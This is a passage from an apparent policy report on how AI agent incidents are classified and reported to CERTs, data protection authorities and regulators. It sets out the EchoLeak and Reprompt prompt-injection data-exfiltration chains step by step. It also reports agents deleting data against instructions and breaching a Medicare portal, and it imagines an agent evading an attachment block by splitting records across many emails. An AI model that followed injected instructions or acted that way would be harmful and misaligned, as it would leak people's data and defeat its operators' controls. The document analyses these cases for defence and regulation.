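In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative evidence on reliability. They coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150, using a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders scored 0.73 on the kind of harm and 0.67 on the kind of failure. By the usual convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on the failure labels as provisional.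 One of the hardest distinctions was between improper and malicious use, which is close to the distinction between a careless user and an attacker.

The researchers also assign each incident only one primary failure. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers label this a reliability failure, although they attribute its severity to the procedure around the detector, in which no human confirmed the alert before police responded. Even if two coders agreed on that label, it would omit the lack of human confirmation, which matters most to whoever oversees the school.

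Bieringer and colleagues found harm harder to label than cause. Three of them tagged five AI security incidents, and their tags overlapped by 71% on average. They disagreed most about harm, where two of the coders had much less background than the third. Their scheme is now the basis of a European reporting standard, but it doesn't yet cover agents.

Two studies report much higher agreement. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer and the paper's author gave identical labels to all 20 sampled incidents. In two cases of invented legal advice or citations, both labelled the legal consequence rather than the model error that produced it. They agreed partly because they made the same choice between consequence and cause, a question that a cause-based reporting rule would raise. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a score of 0.89 when engineers relabelled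 31 production incidents using a shared rulebook with four technical categories. Engineers usually have better records of a failure than newspaper readers do, and the choice between, say, an infrastructure fault and a configuration fault is narrower than the choice between an attack and a misjudgement.

CSET uses a stricter process than most to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Even so, Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but didn't eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

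Language models can label far more incidents than people can, but their agreement with human labels varies. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating may differ from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. ChatGPT's tags overlapped only about 55% with those of Bieringer and colleagues.

Lambros and Wilson compared the classifications of a three-model panel with human judgements in each category. The panel was right 93% of the time when it assigned "prompt injection", but only 13% of the time when it assigned weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text. It was also poor at separating attacks that expose a model's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, because attackers often expose the instructions in order to override them.

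In their only test on agents, they classified just 46 incidents that another OWASP group had already curated. They reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. The two groups may have had different purposes, so the labels that differed aren't necessarily wrong, but an authority should still read the facts behind an agent incident before accepting its security code.

### Many taxonomies, conflicting definitions

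*The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, a 2021 post from the AI Incident Database, says the database will support several taxonomies because "reasonable parties will have well-founded reasons" for classifying the same incident differently. The Replit deletion, for example, involved two problems that need fixing. An engineer could classify it as a permissions fault, because the agent could reach live data, while a safety researcher could classify it as disregard of a clear instruction.

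The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) requires a new classification scheme to have definitions clear enough to settle disputes and categories that do not blame the parties involved. The rule against blame is sensible for a database full of unproven allegations, but it helps explain why the labels are of limited use for reporting, since legal duties fall on particular parties, such as the provider or the operator.

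Sidhu and colleagues accept this variety in taxonomies but want lawmakers to reconcile conflicting legal definitions. The Replit example supports accepting the variety, since the three results don't contradict one another.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, want a single authoritative classification system because the AI Incident Database and another large catalogue, AIAAIC, developed separate schemes that make their records hard to compare. Frase helped to create one such scheme, the CSET framework.

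*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of two databases for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, the search found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database and 77 in the OECD monitor. Removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD results left only three individual cases. Giving one event several labels does little harm, but comparing totals can be badly misleading when databases disagree about what counts as one event.

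The second half of the argument is too strong. The deception clause in California's SB 53 may require a developer to report an event that hurt nobody, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. The developer can obey both laws, but it has to do a second legal analysis. Different definitions may even be desirable when authorities have different jobs, for much the same reason that different taxonomies are desirable.

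Differences between definitions cause more serious problems when the definitions look alike. The OECD counts any disruption of critical infrastructure, but the AI Act requires the disruption to be "serious and irreversible". If an agent cuts power to a district for an hour and engineers restore it, the event meets the OECD definition but may well not meet that part of the Act's. A compliance officer who copies the OECD label into an EU form could therefore misclassify the event.

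A taxonomy category also becomes a definition when a law or official guidance uses it as a test. The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so a disagreement about cause that would be harmless in a catalogue can decide whether the definition applies. Coders agree only modestly on causes, so two companies with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions about whether to notify the government.

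## Reporting a security incident to CERTs

A security team handling an agent failure can send CERTs two kinds of report. A vulnerability report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An incident notification describes something that has already happened to a particular organisation. Vulnerability reporting has mostly been voluntary, but an organisation that fails to report an incident may be breaking the law.

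### Disclosing a vulnerability

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator, usually a CERT, for help. The oldest CERT, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes the details 45 days after first contacting the vendor, even if no fix exists.

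The flaw also gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that MITRE started in 1999. Large vendors generally number the flaws in their own products. The number lets customers, security companies and CERTs confirm they are discussing the same flaw. A weakness qualifies only if somebody could exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Prompt injection usually meets that condition, but an agent deleting a database without outside prompting usually doesn't, unless the investigation finds something an attacker could use, such as a missing permission check.

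EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through the whole process. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how an attacker could chain several weaknesses together:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The instructions in the email are worded as if for a human reader, which helps them past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with company files.
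3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image link that has private data in its web address. Copilot normally removes outside links but misses this one, because it uses a less common way of formatting them.
4. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically through a trusted Microsoft Teams address, and the request delivers the data to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

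The research group Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and Information Security Buzz told readers that they didn't need to do anything. The vulnerability record was published on 11 June, under a number that Microsoft itself had assigned (GCVE, 2025). Three days later, CISA added its assessment that there was no known exploitation, but that criminals could automate the attack and its technical impact could be "total".

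The handling of EchoLeak was a success by the usual standards, since Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. But it depended heavily on Microsoft's goodwill. The process took roughly three times the Coordination Center's usual 45 days. Microsoft began assigning public numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services only in 2024, so a few years earlier it might have fixed EchoLeak without assigning one.

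The fix blocked one way to get data out of one product. Willison notes that researchers had already found the same pattern in a dozen other products. Any system is exposed if it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send data out.

Pustozerova and colleagues list two agent vulnerabilities with 2026 CVE numbers: ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), in the Copilot Studio platform, which businesses use to build their own agents, and Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307). Varonis, a data security company, reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025. The attacker sent the victim a genuine Copilot link with instructions in the web address, and one click ran them in the victim's logged-in session. Copilot's check against leaking data covered only the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server then supplied further instructions one at a time, so nobody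 could tell from the link what data the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026, eight months after it fixed EchoLeak.

### Notifying an incident

Five sets of rules matter most for incidents in Europe and the United States. One of them, the American rule for critical infrastructure, is not yet in force.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
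| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services | The national CERT or another authority the country has chosen | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected hardware | The national CERT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report |
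| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their financial supervisor | A major incident involving information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware, then two further reports |
| CIRCIA (US, pending) | Critical infrastructure organisations | CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment |
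| SEC rule (US) | Companies with publicly traded shares | Investors, through a public filing | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that it is material |

The newest reporting duties, under the Cyber Resilience Act, began on 11 September 2026, the day the online reporting platform opened, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Until then, companies had disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing, according to Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues' *Get Ready* (2026). A manufacturer now files one report, which goes to the CERT in the country of its main establishment and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CERT passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but may delay sharing the details on security grounds. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited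 vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organisations looking after open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop the products concerned. Their part of the law applies later.

EchoLeak would probably not have triggered either of the Act's duties. The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and CISA recorded no exploitation. There had also been no incident, only a demonstration. The Act covers online services mainly where a product needs them in order to work, so many agents that customers reach only through a website may be outside it. A coding agent that people download and install is much more clearly covered.

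### An outage without an attacker

Suppose a domain registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .fr, uses an agent to maintain its servers. The agent misreads a list of retired machines and switches off the live ones. For 20 minutes nobody can look up any address under the domain. No intruder is involved, and the agent has permission to turn servers off.

The registry must report under NIS2, whose definition of an incident does not require an attacker. Springlex's *Article 6 Significant incidents with regard to TLD name registries* (2024) shows that a total loss of a registry's lookup service counts as significant, however short it is. In its early warning, the registry must indicate whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and it can answer no.

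That threshold comes from an EU regulation that sets detailed criteria for digital businesses, including cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces. For all of them, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* lists the theft or leaking of trade secrets as another criterion. The furniture retailer whose agent emailed wholesale prices to a stranger probably had nobody to notify, but it might well have had to report the leak if it also ran a large online marketplace for other shops.

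An ENISA chart also shows that smaller incidents count together if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same root cause and jointly reach the financial threshold. An agent that makes a €60,000 mistake every few weeks could therefore cause a reportable incident without a single large failure. The company will notice this only if it records causes consistently, and people who classify incidents often disagree about causes.

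DORA, which has applied since January 2025, works in a similar way. If the agent had switched off a bank's payment servers, the event would count as an incident because the bank hadn't planned it and it harmed a service. The incident would be major if it affected critical services and passed at least two further thresholds, such as two hours of downtime and €100,000 in costs. DORA doesn't require an attacker for an incident to be reported, but the cause still matters because a successful malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss may count as major without passing two of those thresholds.

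An incident can count as severe under the Cyber Resilience Act even if there was no attacker. It only has to be an event that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. If a vendor released an update that accidentally turned off its agent's permission checks, the vendor might have to report it even if nobody had exploited the mistake.

American law is more complicated. CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, left most of the detail to CISA, which published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under the draft, an incident is reportable "regardless of cause" if it leads to any of these results:

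- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability;
- a serious effect on the safety and resilience of operations;
- a disruption of business or of the delivery of goods and services;
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

The phrase "regardless of cause" means only that the method of attack and the route in don't matter. The event must still have endangered systems or information "without lawful authority", and the draft excludes anything done in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. CISA's example of this exclusion is a contractor who works within the contract but misconfigures a device by mistake and causes an outage. The registry's maintenance agent looks very much like that contractor, so its mistake would probably not be reportable.

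The answer could change if the agent had found an administrator's password and used it to reach servers it had no permission to access. CISA notes that an employee who gains administrative access without authorisation can cause a reportable incident if the effects are serious enough. The same arguably applies to an agent that exceeds its permissions, although the owner could reply that it was still carrying out their request. The final rule would be more useful if CISA settled this point.

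Under the draft, an organisation that does not know the cause of an incident must report it if it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without authority. It need not report if it knows for certain that nobody did. An operator with excellent logs could therefore establish within a day that its own agent caused an outage by mistake and not have to tell CISA, while an operator with poor logs would have to report the same outage. The rule makes sense for catching attacks early, but CISA would receive the vaguest accounts of agent failures and miss some of the best-documented ones.

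The draft requires an incident to have had an actual effect, so a near miss, such as a firewall stopping an agent in time, is not reportable.

The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The review can take up to 90 days. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, expect the main requirements to remain, but some important details are undecided. The draft would cover organisations in 16 sectors if they are too big to count as a small business or meet criteria for their sector. Many companies want CISA to drop the size test, and some warn that the agency will be overwhelmed by trivial reports.

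The SEC, the US regulator of securities markets, has required public companies since December 2023 to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The rule's definition of a cybersecurity incident refers to an "unauthorized occurrence", which the SEC explained when it adopted the rule can include an accident in which nobody acted maliciously. If a listed company's agent published its customer database by mistake, the company would have to decide without unreasonable delay whether the leak was material. If it was, the company would have four business days from that decision to disclose it.

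### Where the CERT model fits agents badly

CERTs became good at handling flaws in ordinary software. A programmer finds the faulty lines and changes them, a test confirms that the old attack no longer works, and the CERT tells everyone to install the new version. A behaviour that a model learned in training isn't located in any particular line of code. The developer can retrain the model, but that may change other behaviour, and nobody can test every sentence that might trigger the old behaviour. The quickest remedy is usually to filter what the model reads or remove its access to a tool, without retraining it. Filters miss some attacks, as EchoLeak showed, so limiting access is generally safer.

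Version numbers are less helpful too. In EchoLeak's record, the affected-versions field contains only a dash, because Microsoft runs a single copy of the service and changes it at will. Customers can't check whether the fix is in place or refuse an update that makes the agent worse.

In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center published a note about two jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The same wording worked on services from several competing companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERTs routinely coordinate several vendors, but these vendors had no shared code to repair. One model may also be part of hundreds of products. The CERT then needs to know which products contain it, and no public register lists them. If the weakness lies only in how an agent's components interact, it isn't obvious which vendor the finder should contact. According to Pustozerova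 and colleagues, it is still an open research question whether a vulnerability found in one agent is also present in others.

Notification rules don't reliably fill this gap. CISA's draft rule requires a supplier whose failure harms its customers to report only if the rule covers the supplier and the supplier itself suffers serious effects. If a model developer's update caused agents at 50 hospitals to delete appointments, each hospital might see an isolated fault. The developer would be best placed to see the pattern but might have no duty to tell CISA.

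Victims see only an intruder and may not know that an agent was involved. Fischer and Presta report that one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. NIS2 requires early warnings so that information is shared at that stage, but the duty falls on the organisation whose own services were affected. The company whose agent broke in usually has no such duty to the victim's CERT.

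CISA's new reporting form, released in November 2026, has the same problem. According to Mascellino, people filing it indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and the form uses terms from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of adversary behaviour, to describe the activity. A victim can fill this in well enough because the techniques are the same whether a person or an agent uses them. It is harder to fill in for an operator whose own agent misbehaved. "Insider threat" is probably the closest choice, because the agent had legitimate access, but an analyst who reads those words will think of a disloyal employee.

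A useful report about an agent may reveal its instructions, its permissions and the private material it was reading. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force a company's secrets into a report. At CISA's public meetings in June, companies expressed a similar concern about storing details of many organisations' unfixed weaknesses in one place. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom of information requests and bars regulators from using their contents for enforcement. Those protections should encourage candour, but they don't help if someone breaks into the system that stores the reports.

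### Attempts to adapt

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the Coordination Center, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The team handles vulnerabilities and incidents in AI systems, drawing on the Center's long-standing contacts with vendors. This arrangement suits flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws, as many do. In one case the Center coordinated, researchers found that graphics chips from several makers let one program read data left behind by another, including a language model's answers. The chip makers could fix this much as they would any other flaw that exposes data in memory. However, the team can't require companies to send it information, and the developer decides whether to retrain a model.

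CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with AI companies and other organisations. It has checklists of what to share when an AI system is attacked or found to be vulnerable, and describes how CISA passes the information on. Participation is voluntary. The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident also includes the words "without lawful authority", so, as with CIRCIA, it is unclear whether the definition covers an agent that does damage while using permissions its operator gave it. Organisations can still share such a case with CISA, and for now this is probably the most practical way to report an agent failure to a national CERT in the United States.

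Staffing also constrains CERTs. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026). New recruits will help with the volume of reports, but a CERT would still be wise to call an AI safety institute to find out why an agent acted as it did.

### Why the police may have nobody to charge

Victims of an intrusion often call the police as well. If an attacker hijacked the agent through prompt injection, the police can treat the case like any other hack, because the attacker used the agent as a tool. The case is much harder if the agent acted without instructions, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent and prosecutors can't charge an AI agent.

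The best comparison is United States v. Morris, one of the oldest cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread faster than he expected and disabled thousands of machines. The US government responded by funding the first CERT, at Carnegie Mellon. Morris argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. An operator whose agent breaks into another company's system during a permitted task has a better defence than Morris did, since the operator intended neither the damage nor the access.

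Carelessness probably isn't enough for a conviction, because the Act punishes reckless damage only when the person gained access intentionally. A prosecutor might try to show that the operator knew the agent would break in and let it continue. The incidents of 2026 have made that easier to argue, particularly against a company that had already seen the same agent do it. But knowing that agents sometimes break into systems isn't the same as knowing that this one was about to. Charging the company instead of an individual doesn't solve the problem, because prosecutors generally still have to find an employee who had the necessary intent.

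A victim has good reason to contact the police early, because it doesn't yet know whether a person or an agent was responsible. The police can also seek court orders for records showing whose account the intruder used, which a CERT usually can't do. If the account belongs to an AI company that was running a test, the police may identify the operator and still have no crime to charge it with.

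## Reporting a personal data breach to data protection authorities

A data protection authority can act on a leak that nobody intended, whereas prosecutors generally need a suspect who intended the break-in. The organisation responsible for the data usually has to report the leak to the authority under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Britain has kept in a very similar form.

### Whether an agent's mistake is a breach of security

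Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. Personal data means information about an identifiable person. The definition covers accidents as well as unlawful acts.

The phrase "breach of security" is hard to apply to agent failures. An agent that emails a customer file to the wrong person may have used a valid account and a working mail tool. No intruder was involved, so an engineer might reasonably think that no breach of security occurred.

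The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities agree common guidance, takes a broader view. Its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) count "incidents from internal processing that breach security principles" as security incidents. Accidental disclosure breaches one of those principles, confidentiality. In one of the guidelines' examples, an outsider tells a company that he has accidentally received a customer's data, and proves it. The EDPB considers this clear evidence of a breach, whatever caused the mistake.

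A legal commentary, *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, treats a breach of security as a separate requirement, so an organisation can process data unlawfully without having a breach to report. For example, a shop's AI agent might infer from purchases which customers are pregnant, and the shop might use the results for advertising. That could well be illegal, but nobody has lost, altered or leaked any data.

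The case is harder when an agent has authority to choose who receives data. Suppose a shop lets its agent decide which couriers need customers' addresses, and the agent sends addresses to a courier that isn't handling the orders. That courier had no right to receive them, even though the agent had permission to send them. Because the EDPB's guidance on disclosure focuses on the recipient, the agent's broad permissions probably don't exempt the shop from reporting.

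Deleting or corrupting personal data is also a breach, and so is making it temporarily unavailable, except during planned maintenance. If an agent restarts a patient database in the middle of the day on its own initiative, the outage is unlikely to count as planned maintenance.

### Who has to report

The GDPR gives the main duties to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. An AI agent can't be a controller or a processor. Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* reports that the ICO, Britain's data protection authority, emphasised in a report on agentic AI that agents have no legal personality. The ICO also expects it to become harder to tell controllers from processors when several vendors supply parts of one agent.

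The Spanish authority's guide, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), is the most practical on this point. It compares the agent's dealings with those the business would have if employees did the same work:

- The business that uses an agent for its own purposes is the controller.
- A company that supplies the agent as a service, and handles the business's customer data in doing so, is a processor. The same applies to a company that hosts the language model, if the agent sends it personal data.
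- An independent business the agent deals with, such as a car hire firm that supplies an employee's billing records, is a controller in its own right.
- A service that receives only an anonymous query, such as a request for opening hours, has no role under data protection law.

The operator of an agent will therefore usually be the controller, even if it has never seen the model or the servers.

A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, and it doesn't have to assess the risk first. If one incident affects several customers, the processor must tell each of them. If a developer's update made agents at 50 hospitals delete appointments, CISA's draft rule might not require the developer to report it. Under the GDPR, the developer would have to tell all 50 hospitals if it was their processor. Each hospital would then decide for itself whether to notify the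 authority.

### When the clock starts and who must hear

The controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of the breach. The EDPB interprets "aware" as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach occurred, but it can't wait until it knows why. If a stranger reports receiving a file of personal data and attaches it, the controller is aware immediately. If a processor finds the breach, the controller's 72 hours in principle start when the processor tells it.

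The guidelines don't address breaches that only an agent has recorded. An agent's log may record that it sent the wrong file, but no employee may read the log for a week. The controller probably isn't aware of the breach during that week, since a software record doesn't legally count as the controller's knowledge. But the GDPR also expects controllers to have measures that detect breaches promptly, so an authority could still criticise the delay.

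The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the remedy. The controller can supply details in stages and must explain the delay if it notifies after 72 hours. A company that doesn't yet know whether its agent was hijacked can therefore report on time and list the cause as unknown.

The controller must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to create a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that temporarily loses access to critical records, which could lead to cancelled operations, with a media company that can't send its newsletter for a few hours. The newsletter failure probably needs only the internal record that the law requires for every breach.

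If the breach is likely to create a *high* risk, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay and in plain language. IITR's text of *EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) Article 34* includes exceptions, such as when encryption has made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it.

### One leak with three possible causes

An electricity supplier hires a software company to run an agent that answers billing questions. The agent emails a file to an outside address whose owner nobody can identify. The file lists 4,000 customers with their bank account numbers and unpaid bills.

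The supplier is the controller and the software company is its processor. The supplier must notify the authority and should tell the customers, because the data exposes them to fraud and embarrassment. Those duties apply whichever of the following explanations is correct. The risk could be greater if someone set out to steal the file, because that person is more likely to misuse it, but it is serious whenever unknown people have customers' bank details.

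In one version, an attacker hid instructions in a billing enquiry. The supplier is the victim of a crime, but the authority will still ask why the agent could read mail from strangers, reach the whole customer ledger and send files without approval. The AEPD endorses a "Rule of 2", under which an agent may have any two of those abilities without human supervision, but not all three. A supplier that ignored this rule would struggle to show that its security was appropriate.

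In another version, an engineer at the software company gave the agent access to the whole ledger, although it needed only one customer's account at a time. The agent then attached the wrong file. This is the easiest case for the authority, since restricting access is an ordinary security measure. Processors have their own duty to keep data secure, so the authority could act against the software company, the supplier or both. The change logs and the contract would help the authority determine who was responsible for the permissions.

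In the last version, the agent needed the whole ledger because it also matched payments to bills. No attacker interfered, and the agent had clear instructions never to send customer files outside the company. It sent the file anyway because that seemed the quickest way to settle a complaint. The AEPD calls this kind of disclosure "behavioural misalignment" and lists it among the risks of *authorised* processing. Controllers are expected to manage those risks, so the supplier can't simply blame the model.

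The authority would ask whether a written instruction was an adequate safeguard. The AEPD suggests requiring a person to approve mass transfers of data and installing automatic cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally. A supplier that relied only on the instruction would have a weak case. Its case would be much stronger if it had blocked large attachments and tested the block, but the agent had got around it by pasting the records into hundreds of short emails.

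In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that unauthorised access does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. The court also ruled that year that authorities can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. These rulings matter most when an agent is misaligned, because the supplier may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. That argument is harder to make now that regulators have published warnings about such behaviour.

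Failing to notify is a separate infringement from poor security and, according to the EDPB, carries a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Unlike a report under CIRCIA, a GDPR notification goes to the authority that may later fine the company. This gives companies an incentive to describe an unexplained leak as an attack. Authorities should be sceptical of that label until they have seen the agent's logs.

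### What the authorities can examine

An authority investigating a leak can also ask whether the agent needed the data, whether the company had a legal basis for using it, and how long the agent's memory kept it. The AEPD warns against blaming the employee who was supposed to supervise the agent when the fault lies in how the company designed the work.

The logs that help establish the cause often contain personal data about customers and staff, so they also raise a privacy problem. The AEPD wants companies to keep detailed records of what their agents do, but also to strictly limit how long they store data. The sensible compromise is to seal the incident records, restrict who can read them, and delete the rest on schedule.

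The authority's remit covers only personal data, so it would have no grounds to investigate if the electricity supplier's agent had sent out a map of the power network instead. The AEPD's guide accordingly excludes agents that process no personal data.

The data protection authority judges what the organisations did with the personal data. It can order the supplier to restrict its agent, but it has no general mandate to find out whether the same model ignores instructions elsewhere. An AI safety institute is better placed to test that, but the GDPR's breach rules don't require anyone to send the institute the notification.

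### What regulators have said, and a Spanish case

Most of what regulators have published concerns prevention. The law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* reports that the ICO and the AEPD both published on agents at the start of 2026. According to Mondaq, the ICO's report isn't formal guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor included agentic AI in its TechSonar report on emerging technologies for 2025–2026.

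Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. On 4 December it published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach, and the commission secured commitments that they would not. It was also concerned that people who write to someone whose inbox is connected to an agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. The commission acted because it considered the planned training unlawful, and it didn't need a breach to intervene, which shows how useful the authorities' broader remit can be.

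In September, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach caused by an attack carried out with an AI agent. The AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes an agent that searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then found flaws inside the application, which let it alter personal data and open invoices, according to Noticia's *В Испании расследуют первую атаку ИИ на персональные данные*. The AEPD stressed that this account came from the affected organisation and still had to be checked.

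The agent in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) came from outside and targeted the organisation that reported the breach, although the headline could suggest that a company's own agent had leaked its data. The case is therefore of little help in predicting how the agency would treat the electricity supplier. It shows that a victim can notify without knowing who sent the agent or whether anyone directed it, which was also unclear to the Australian government when an agent entered its Medicare portal.

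Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, already receives many reports in which organisations don't attribute the breach to an outsider. Of the 204 notifications filed through its online form in January, 140 gave an external origin and the other 64 did not, according to its monthly figures (AEPD, 2026).

### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach and would use a common template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. They would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). Notifications would go to a single EU reporting point.

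| Invented incident | Likely duty now | Under the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a newsletter's mailing list offline for an afternoon | Keep an internal record | The same |
| An agent sends 30 customers' delivery addresses to another customer | Notify the authority within 72 hours | No notice to the authority |
| An agent sends patients' records to a stranger | Notify the authority within 72 hours and tell the patients | Notify the authority within 96 hours and tell the patients |

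These changes are not yet law, so the current deadline and threshold still apply. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The higher threshold would spare authorities many trivial reports. But small leaks are often the first sign that an agent has a recurring fault, and authorities would no longer hear about most of them. Companies would also lose a useful check on their judgement. At present, a company that considers a breach only moderately risky must usually notify the authority, which can disagree and order the company to tell the people affected.

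### American state laws

All 50 American states have breach notification laws, but most protect far fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. California's law covers data such as Social Security numbers and medical information when combined with a person's name. It covers a bank account number only together with any code or password needed to get into the account. The electricity supplier might therefore have no duty to notify Californian customers in any of the three versions. New York's law also covers account numbers that somebody could use without a password, so the supplier might have to notify customers there.

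In California, a breach generally means unauthorised acquisition of the data, while New York also counts unauthorised access. Neither state requires proof that a hacker was involved. The state laws also focus more on telling the people affected. Since January 2026, a business in California has generally had 30 days to notify them, and it must send the attorney general a copy of the notice if the breach affects more than 500 residents.

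California's breach-reporting law exempts data that "an employee or agent" of the business acquires in good faith for the business's purposes, provided that nobody misuses it or discloses it further without authority. The legislators meant "agent" to cover people and firms acting for the business. A company whose AI agent opened files it should not have opened might try to rely on that wording, but the exemption wouldn't apply once the agent had emailed those files to a stranger.

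## Reporting a serious incident under the EU AI Act

If an agent injures a patient without exposing, altering or destroying personal data, the GDPR does not require a report. The EU AI Act may require one, but only for some AI systems and only for a short list of harms.

Under the Act, providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report them to the AI Office. As of December 2026, only the AI Office's channel is in regular use, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

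### The four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to (a) death or serious harm to health, (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (c) infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

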